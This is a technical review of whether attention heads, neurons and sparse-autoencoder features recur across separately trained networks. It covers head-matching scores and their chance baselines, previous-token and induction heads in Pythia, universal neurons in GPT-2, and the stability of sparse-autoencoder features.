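When one head attends to the previous token and another to the first token, their attention matrices for a three-token prompt agree in two of three rows, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second token's previous token is also the first. Their cosine similarity is 0.67, and it falls to 0.40 with 5 tokens and 0.04 with 50. Scores for mismatched heads therefore fall as prompts get longer, even if each head's behaviour doesn't change. Two identical heads would score 1 at any length, so the drop does show that the matches were imperfect, but scores on short prompts greatly understate the difference.

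Trained heads also tend to share attention patterns. Many put a large part of their attention on the first token of a prompt, whatever that token is. If two heads each put 60% of their attention on the first token and the other 40% on a single token that always differs between them, their similarity on a long prompt is about 0.69, close to the average for the least stable layer.

Bali and colleagues do not report a chance level for these scores, or scores for untrained models, which could be high. Untrained heads have small weights, so they all spread their attention fairly evenly over the tokens they can see. A rough calculation from the paper's published settings puts the similarity between two untrained heads in the first layer at about 0.8 for prompts of this length. Heads in the fifth layer may therefore have ended up less alike than untrained heads. This makes 0.70 hard to interpret,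 but it wouldn't mean that nothing recurs, since Hermann and Lampinen's texture networks were also less alike than untrained ones.

Step 3 raises scores further by keeping only the best match. If the similarities between unrelated heads followed a bell curve, the best of 8 would on average be 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 would be 1.8. This may partly explain why the gap between the most and least stable layers was somewhat smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8.

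Step 3 is also a form of semi-matching, so several heads in one run can match the same head in the other. Suppose a layer has seven first-token heads and one previous-token head in run A, but one first-token head and seven previous-token heads in run B. Every head in run A has a perfect match, so the layer's stability is 1, even though the two runs have very different numbers of each type of head. One-to-one matching would give only two perfect pairs.

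Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within a single run and found that heads in the early and late layers closely resembled others in their own layer, while the middle layers had the most distinctive heads. The most stable layers are thus also the ones where a head has many near-copies it could be matched to. The first layer's score of 1.0 is therefore good evidence that its kinds of attention pattern recur across runs, but weak evidence that each head has its own counterpart.

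The dip in the middle layers could have the same cause. A distinctive head is harder to match than a common one, even if both kinds recur equally often. Comparing a head's best match in another run with its best match among the other heads in its own layer could separate the two explanations. If the match in the other run is much closer, the head has a real counterpart there.

Attention heads can be matched one to one across separately trained models. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* pairs them by solving an assignment problem, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm. The latter tested several distance measures, and four of them, including cosine distance, gave very similar results. Choosing a null baseline is harder than choosing a distance measure.

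### Weight decay makes attention patterns more alike

The training method had the clearest influence on stability. AdamW differs from Adam in its weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Using AdamW raised stability in all the models without feed-forward layers and in the 8- and 12-layer models with them, but the gains were small in shallower models with feed-forward layers. Perplexity hardly changed, so two training methods can produce about equally good models whose heads recur to different degrees.

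Bali and colleagues chose AdamW because layers with large query weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to, tended to be less stable. In the 18 configurations with more than two layers, the correlation between a layer's average query-weight size and its stability was always negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. The eight two-layer configurations provide almost no further evidence, because a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1. They also confirmed that AdamW made the heads' outputs smaller, though this is not the same as measuring the query weights.

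The result that linear networks with the smallest weights share their geometry does not directly explain why weight decay would make attention matrices more alike. A head's attention depends on the product of its query weights and its key weights, which determine what each token can be matched on. Dividing the same product differently between the two leaves the attention matrix unchanged, so if weight decay has this effect, it must work by changing the patterns that the heads learn.

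AdamW may make attention more evenly spread, because smaller query and key weights produce smaller differences between token scores. Two heads that spread their attention evenly have a similarity of 1, whereas one such head and a previous-token head have a similarity of only 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. AdamW could therefore raise stability without making any role more likely to recur. If so, it should also raise the similarity between different heads of the same run by a comparable amount.

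### Whether the unstable heads matter

Bali and colleagues tested whether unstable heads contribute little to a model by setting the output of one head at a time to zero in the anchor run and recording the rise in perplexity. They then correlated this rise with stability across the heads of each layer. The correlations became more negative in later layers, so the less stable heads there tended to matter more than others in the same layer.

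The researchers describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test also does not fully support the paper's conclusion that the components most critical for performance may be the hardest to replicate. Each correlation compares heads within one layer, so it cannot show that unstable heads in late layers matter more than stable heads elsewhere.

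### The residual stream

Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Bali and colleagues used CKA to compare this total across runs and found it consistently more stable than the heads. They suggest that this stability helps explain how runs with different attention patterns produce similar outputs.

As with rotated responses, a layer can make the same overall contribution in two runs even when its individual heads differ. Suppose run A has one head that attends only to the previous token and another that attends only to the first token, while both heads in run B split their attention equally between the two. If all four heads transform what they collect in the same way, each pair adds the same total to the residual stream. Yet on a 50-token prompt, each head in run A has a similarity of only 0.72 to its best match in run B.

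The measurements don't establish how large this effect is, because they put heads and residual stream on different scales. A CKA of 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 have different chance levels. The smaller models' residual streams are 512 numbers wide. By the formula of Gröger and colleagues for linear CKA, two unrelated streams of that width would score about 0.84 if each of the 100 prompts supplied one response, but only 0.11 if 4,000 separate tokens did. (The formula assumes uncorrelated units, and Bali's team used the exponential version of CKA, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

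A fairer comparison would use the same measure for the attention heads and the residual stream. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) had already shown a way. It scored each head by its best match in another model, but it also joined the attention weights of all the heads in a layer into one table and compared the tables by several measures, including CKA. If the residual stream still scored higher than such tables, relative to chance, the conclusion would be much safer.

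Bali and colleagues also plotted all the heads in their models using a method close to RSA. They computed an RDM of each head's outputs over the prompts, then placed heads with similar RDMs near one another. Heads from different configurations grouped by relative depth, so a head halfway through a shallow model resembled heads halfway through deeper ones. This suggests that a head's function depends on its relative depth. They did not design the plot to show whether individual heads have counterparts.

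### The same timing in different layers

Another approach is to define a role in advance and look for it in every run. Trott did this for previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of open language models with saved versions from throughout training. He used nine seeds in each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A head's score is the average weight that each token gives to the one before it:

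R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens and A(i, i − 1) is the weight that token i gives to token i − 1. A score of 0.8 means that the head spends 80% of its attention on previous tokens.

In every run, the highest score of any head began to rise steeply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves of this score had an average correlation of 0.99 between two runs of the same model size, compared with 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Any two curves that stay low, climb at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly, so these correlations are less impressive than they look, but the shared timing is still notable. Larger models differed mainly in that their scores rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak.

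The heads' location varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed mostly in layer 3 in some runs and mostly in layer 4 in others. Permutation symmetry makes a head's index within a layer arbitrary, but not its layer, because the layers run in order, each working on the output of the previous ones.

It is unclear whether these runs differed only in their starting weights. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced the additional seeds, reports that the data order also differed, whereas *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) describes an identical sequence of training batches. The first description is probably right, since it comes from the people who trained the models. If so, the timing recurs even when the data arrive in a different order.

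Rivière and Trott looked for attention heads with a more meaningful role in the same nine runs of a 14-million-parameter model. Their sentences contain an ambiguous noun after a word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated lamb" or "friendly lamb", and they measured how much attention each head directed from the noun to that word. This attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every run. The head that directed the most attention to the word was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

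These results match those for previous-token heads so closely that both may largely concern the same heads. The clarifying word always came immediately before the noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would score highly. Rivière and Trott tested this in the main Pythia-14M run, which is separate from the nine, by inserting words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two leading heads still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to "of". Disabling these two heads impaired the main model's ability to separate the noun's meanings more than disabling other heads in the layer did. They did not repeat either test on the nine seeds, so the seed comparison shows that an attention pattern recurs, but not that heads with this function do.

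### The same roles with different numbers of heads

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares four training runs of a language model with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 3 million parameters. The runs differed in starting weights and in the order of the training data. Earlier work had identified several types of attention head in these models, including the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After "the cat … the", for example, it predicts "cat". An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

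| Run | Previous-token heads (layer 1) | Current-token heads (layer 1) | Induction heads (layer 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

All three roles recur in all four runs, but the number of heads in each role sometimes differs. Reordering the heads therefore cannot pair every head in run 1 with a head in run 2 that has the same role, although semi-matching could. Each role appears in the same layers in every run, unlike in Pythia, but in a two-layer model an induction head that needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer can only be in the second layer.

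Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in larger structure. They estimated a susceptibility for each of the 16 heads on each of many tokens in context. The susceptibility measures how small changes to the head's weights affect the prediction of that token. A negative value suggests that the head supports the prediction, and a positive value suggests that the head works against it. This gives each token a list of 16 numbers, which they plotted with UMAP, a method that places tokens with similar lists close together.

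In all four runs, the picture had much the same shape, with the same kinds of token in the same regions. For instance, tokens that complete a repeated sequence lay along one side and word endings along the opposite side. In run 1, this arrangement was absent early in training and appeared as the induction heads formed, so it can't come from the text alone. The runs did differ somewhat during training. In runs 1 and 2, a group of tokens that follow long stretches of blank space split off from the rest and later rejoined it, but in runs 3 and 4 it never split off.

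The resemblance between the pictures was judged by eye. In run 1, a single direction, which separates tokens that most heads support from tokens that most heads work against, accounts for 95% of the variance in the susceptibilities. The direction most closely tied to the induction heads accounts for under 3%. Two runs could therefore produce pictures with a similar overall shape even if their heads specialised differently. RSA could quantify the resemblance, using each token's 16 susceptibilities as the response. Removing the dominant direction first would test whether the finer structure also recurs.

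## Single neurons and learned features across runs

The smallest part of a network that can specialise is a single unit, usually called a neuron in papers on language models. Researchers asked whether units recur across training runs before they asked the same about attention heads or experts. Li and colleagues gave an early answer using their four image classifiers.

### Matching the units of image networks

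Li and colleagues recorded every unit's responses to the ImageNet validation images, then correlated each unit of one network with every unit in the same layer of another. In these convolutional layers, a unit is a channel, which applies one filter at every position in the image. The table gives the share of units in the first network that did not correlate above 0.5 with any unit in the second.

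| Convolutional layer | Units | No match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, correlations ranged from near 1 for the best-matched units to about 0.3 for the worst-matched. Li's team concluded that networks share a core of units, while rarer units appear only in some networks. Matching units by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations, gave similar results, with seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer staying the same.

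A unit without a counterpart in the other network may still correspond to several units there. To test this, the researchers predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, the prediction used 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of units in the two networks respond to the same distinctions but divide them differently among the units.

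The evidence for this is stronger in the first layer than in the second. Predictions from a few units had an error of 0.235 in the first layer and 0.392 in the second. A model that predicts nothing probably has an error of about 0.5, since the error in all five layers was close to that with the strongest penalty. In the three deeper layers, the error was at least 0.43 even without a penalty, and Li's team could not tell whether those layers really differed or the fitting had failed.

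### Matching groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, gave an exact definition of a match between groups. They describe a unit by the list of its responses to many inputs, and a group by every list that a weighted sum of its units can produce. A group X in one run matches a group Y in another if

dist(z, span(Y)) ≤ ε‖z‖ for the response list z of every unit in X,

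and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. Here dist is the distance from z to the closest list that Y can produce, and ε is the permitted error as a fraction of the length of z.

In the earlier example of two runs whose responses differ by a 45-degree rotation, the two units of run A, as a pair, exactly match the two units of run B. A single unit of run A matches a single unit of run B only if ε is at least 0.71. Wang and colleagues call a match that cannot be split into smaller ones a simple match. If single units recurred across runs, many simple matches would pair one unit with one unit.

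The algorithm for finding the largest match starts with all the units in both layers. It repeatedly removes any unit that the remaining units of the other layer cannot reproduce within ε, and stops when no such units are left. The similarity score is the share of units that remain.

Wang's team trained five networks from different starting weights for each experiment, using two families of convolutional network (VGG and ResNet) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Similarity between the trained networks was almost zero in most convolutional layers of the deep networks. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output, but even there they found very few small matches. They attribute the similarity near the output to accurate networks having to give similar answers.

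These results look much worse than Li's, partly because the thresholds differ. If a unit has a single counterpart with correlation r, its relative distance from that counterpart is about √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5, which was enough for Li's table, therefore corresponds to an ε of 0.87. With ε at 0.5, a single counterpart would need a correlation of 0.87.

The score can also change abruptly with ε. Suppose 70% of the variance of every unit lies in directions that both networks share, and the other 30% is specific to each network. Every unit then has a relative distance of √0.3, or about 0.55. With ε at 0.5, the algorithm removes every unit and the similarity is 0, but with ε at 0.6, it keeps them all and the similarity is 1. A score near zero is therefore compatible with the finding by Kornblith and colleagues that CKA almost always matches a layer to the same layer in a retrained network.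 Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different things or subspace matching was the wrong measure.

### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for recurring neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2-small and GPT-2-medium, using five training runs of each model with different random seeds. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one run with those of every neuron in the other four, including neurons in other layers, on 100 million tokens of text.

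Some correlation would appear even if the runs shared only their geometry, so they subtracted a baseline. They multiplied the responses of each layer in the other run by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them, and again took the highest correlation. The excess correlation of neuron i is

ϱᵢ = the average over the other four runs of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ),

where ρᵢⱼ is its correlation with neuron j and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is its correlation with direction j after the rotation. If a neuron's best matches average 0.85 and its best matches after rotation average 0.25, its excess is 0.60.

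Gurnee's team call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. In GPT-2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or just over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2-small. The team suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but three models are too few to establish this, and Pythia-160M has a low share despite being small.

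A feature that occupies one neuron in run A may be spread over five neurons in run B. The feature then recurs, even though there may be no single neuron in run B that correlates strongly with the one in run A. The low share therefore does not mean that 99% of what the neurons compute is specific to one run.

The few universal neurons recur quite reliably. On average, such a neuron's correlation with its best match was only 0.105 higher in the most similar run than in the least similar one, so a neuron with a close counterpart in one run usually had one in every run.

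However, taking each neuron's highest correlation is a form of semi-matching, so near-duplicates can inflate the share of neurons with a match, as with attention heads. For example, 105 of GPT-2-medium's neurons respond to the beginning-of-text token, and all of them could match the same neuron in another run.

Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly, and many respond to something easy to identify. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. Others respond when the previous token contains a comma, or in passages about Canada or Japan. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a universal neuron that responds most to the letter itself and less to tokens that begin with it.

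They also found that some neuron roles recur at about the same depth across runs, even though few individual neurons have close counterparts in other runs. Some neurons raise the probability of a related set of next tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while others lower the probability of such a set. In all five runs of GPT-2-medium, neurons that raise probabilities become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and neurons that lower them become much more common at the very end.

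*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and grew steadily in number, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly raised the models' error, which is some evidence that they matter. But Gurnee's team had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so the fairest comparison is with removing other neurons whose weights are equally large.

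### Alignment that RSA cannot detect

Gurnee's baseline, which rotates one run's responses at random, can distinguish runs whose units have similar tuning from runs whose units are different mixtures of the same directions. RSA with Euclidean distance cannot. The rotation lowers the correlation between matched units in the first case but makes little difference in the second.

This limit of RSA also applies to the ten-seed study of experts. Even if two experts from different runs had identical RDMs, their units might not correspond.

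*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) raises the same issue for neuroscience, where researchers increasingly use RSA and similar methods. If brains favour particular axes, those methods miss that regularity.

Image networks seem to favour some axes, since *Soft Matching Distance* found their units aligned better than chance. But beating chance is a weak test, and the result is compatible with Gurnee's finding that few neurons recur closely. If 5% of the units in a layer had near-perfect counterparts and the rest were arbitrary mixtures, the average match would still be better than after a random rotation.

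*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) examines why networks favour certain axes. It points out that image networks have units that respond selectively to categories such as faces or food, even though the networks have no information about the biological importance of those categories, which could explain such selectivity in people. Like *Soft Matching Distance*, it points to activation functions such as ReLU, and it proposes that they make some axes more useful for the task than others.

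To test this hypothesis, the researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an extra term in the training objective that pushed a network's units either towards the axes of a reference network or away from them. They measured the alignment by soft matching. If the hypothesis is right, the task should be harder for networks pushed away from those axes.

### The same algorithm with different components

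Units can also fail to match because two runs solve the task with different components. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied this in *A Toy Model of Universality*, using small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. A group can be thought of as a set of operations, such as turns of a clock hand or reorderings of five objects, where doing two in a row is always equivalent to doing a single operation from the set. The network receives two operations and has to output the equivalent single operation.

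According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks convert each operation into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and give the highest score to the operation whose matrix matches the product. Every group has a fixed list of basic ways to do this conversion, called irreducible representations, and a network can use one or several.

Adding hours on a 12-hour clock is a simple example. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. One network might represent each hour as a turn of 30 degrees, which puts 7 at 210 degrees and 8 at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, the position of 3. Another network might use 150 degrees per hour, which puts 7 at 330 degrees and 8 at 120. These also add up to 450 degrees, and 3 is again at 90.

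Both networks use the same algorithm and never make a mistake, but the first puts 12 next to 1 and the second puts 12 next to 5. Over all 66 pairs of hours, the Euclidean distances in the two networks have a Pearson correlation of −0.32. RSA would therefore miss the shared algorithm, and no reordering or rotation of the units would reveal it either.

The researchers trained networks from 50 random seeds on the 120 reorderings of five objects and recorded which of six representations each network used (excluding the trivial one, which treats all reorderings alike). Two were the most common, three appeared less often, and the most complex never appeared. Most networks used two, but some used more. Networks consistently learned the simplest representation early; it records only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps.

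The seed therefore affected the outcome, but some outcomes were much more likely than others. Chughtai's team describe their results as evidence for "weak universality", in which networks share general principles, and against "strong universality", in which they share specific features and circuits.

The representation a network uses also determines what its neurons do. In the network that the researchers analysed most closely, 119 of the 128 hidden neurons handled the main representation, seven handled another, and two were always inactive. A network that used a different representation in place of the main one would have no counterparts to those 119 neurons.

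To check that these representations explained the network's behaviour, the researchers kept only the part of its output scores that the two representations predicted. The error on new examples fell by 70%. They also report the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each. This is strong evidence about a small mathematical task for which researchers can list every possible component in advance. No such list exists for photographs or ordinary text, where a component found in only one run could be one of many alternatives or an accident.

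### Features from sparse autoencoders

If single neurons mix several subjects, they may be the wrong parts to compare. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It is a small additional network that learns to write each response h of a trained model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢeᵢ.

Each direction eᵢ is a feature, zᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. Most zᵢ are zero for any one token. A common design, TopK, keeps only the k most active features.

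The autoencoder also starts from random weights, so different seeds can produce different features from the same language model. These differences reflect instability in the analysis, like the varying results of repeated circuit searches on ESM-3, and are not evidence about the effects of retraining the language model.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this instability in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Each feature has one set of weights for detecting it and another for using it to reconstruct the layer's activations. They matched features between the autoencoders one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once for each set of weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both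 cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

The autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Even with nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had a clear subject, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder therefore misses features that another would find, and a feature with a clear subject may not recur.

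Earlier studies found more than 90% overlap in GPT-2, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training as robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier figures came from smaller autoencoders that used ReLU instead of TopK. They also found higher overlap with ReLU.

### Stable features and shared subspaces

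In a much larger test, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one autoencoder, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other autoencoders and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

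The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov's team used a different model and fewer features, and required only the directions eᵢ to match. The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance in either case. In a space of 768 dimensions, like GPT-2's, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with it.

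The table compares several designs on the same layer. L1 penalises the total activity of the features, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

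The ReLU design has hardly any unstable features but reproduces the model's responses less accurately. More training does not remove the instability in TopK, where about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

Stable features account for most of what the autoencoder does. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage. Unstable features also tend to concern superficial properties of the text. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

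Gerasimov's team also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, a control that many studies of recurrence lack. Stable features largely disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Agreement between the autoencoders on the trained GPT-2 must therefore come mainly from what GPT-2 learned.

Taken together, unstable features occupy much the same subspace in every autoencoder, so they are not just noise. The directions that best summarise one autoencoder's unstable features fit another's almost as well. This is better evidence of a shared subspace than the share of variance those directions capture, because the subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space, and a random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of the variance of evenly spread features.

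The researchers showed how this can happen by simulating responses built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many sets of directions can describe a plane about equally well, so the set an autoencoder learns depends on the seed. Li's team had described something similar in the first layers of image networks, where groups of units covered the same subspace with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

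### Features in separately trained models

When researchers compare features between two training runs of a language model, both the model and the autoencoder can differ. The directions eᵢ are no longer directly comparable, since the two models may not share a set of axes. Researchers can avoid that problem by giving both models the same text and correlating when the features are active. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that found corresponding features even in language models with different architectures.

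To isolate the effect of retraining, a study would need several autoencoders for each run of the language model. If 50% of features reappeared in a second autoencoder on the same model, and 45% in an autoencoder on a retrained model, retraining would account for a loss of only 5 percentage points, even though the 45% alone would suggest that most features are specific to one run. The five GPT-2 runs that Gurnee's team used would suit this test because they share an architecture and training data.
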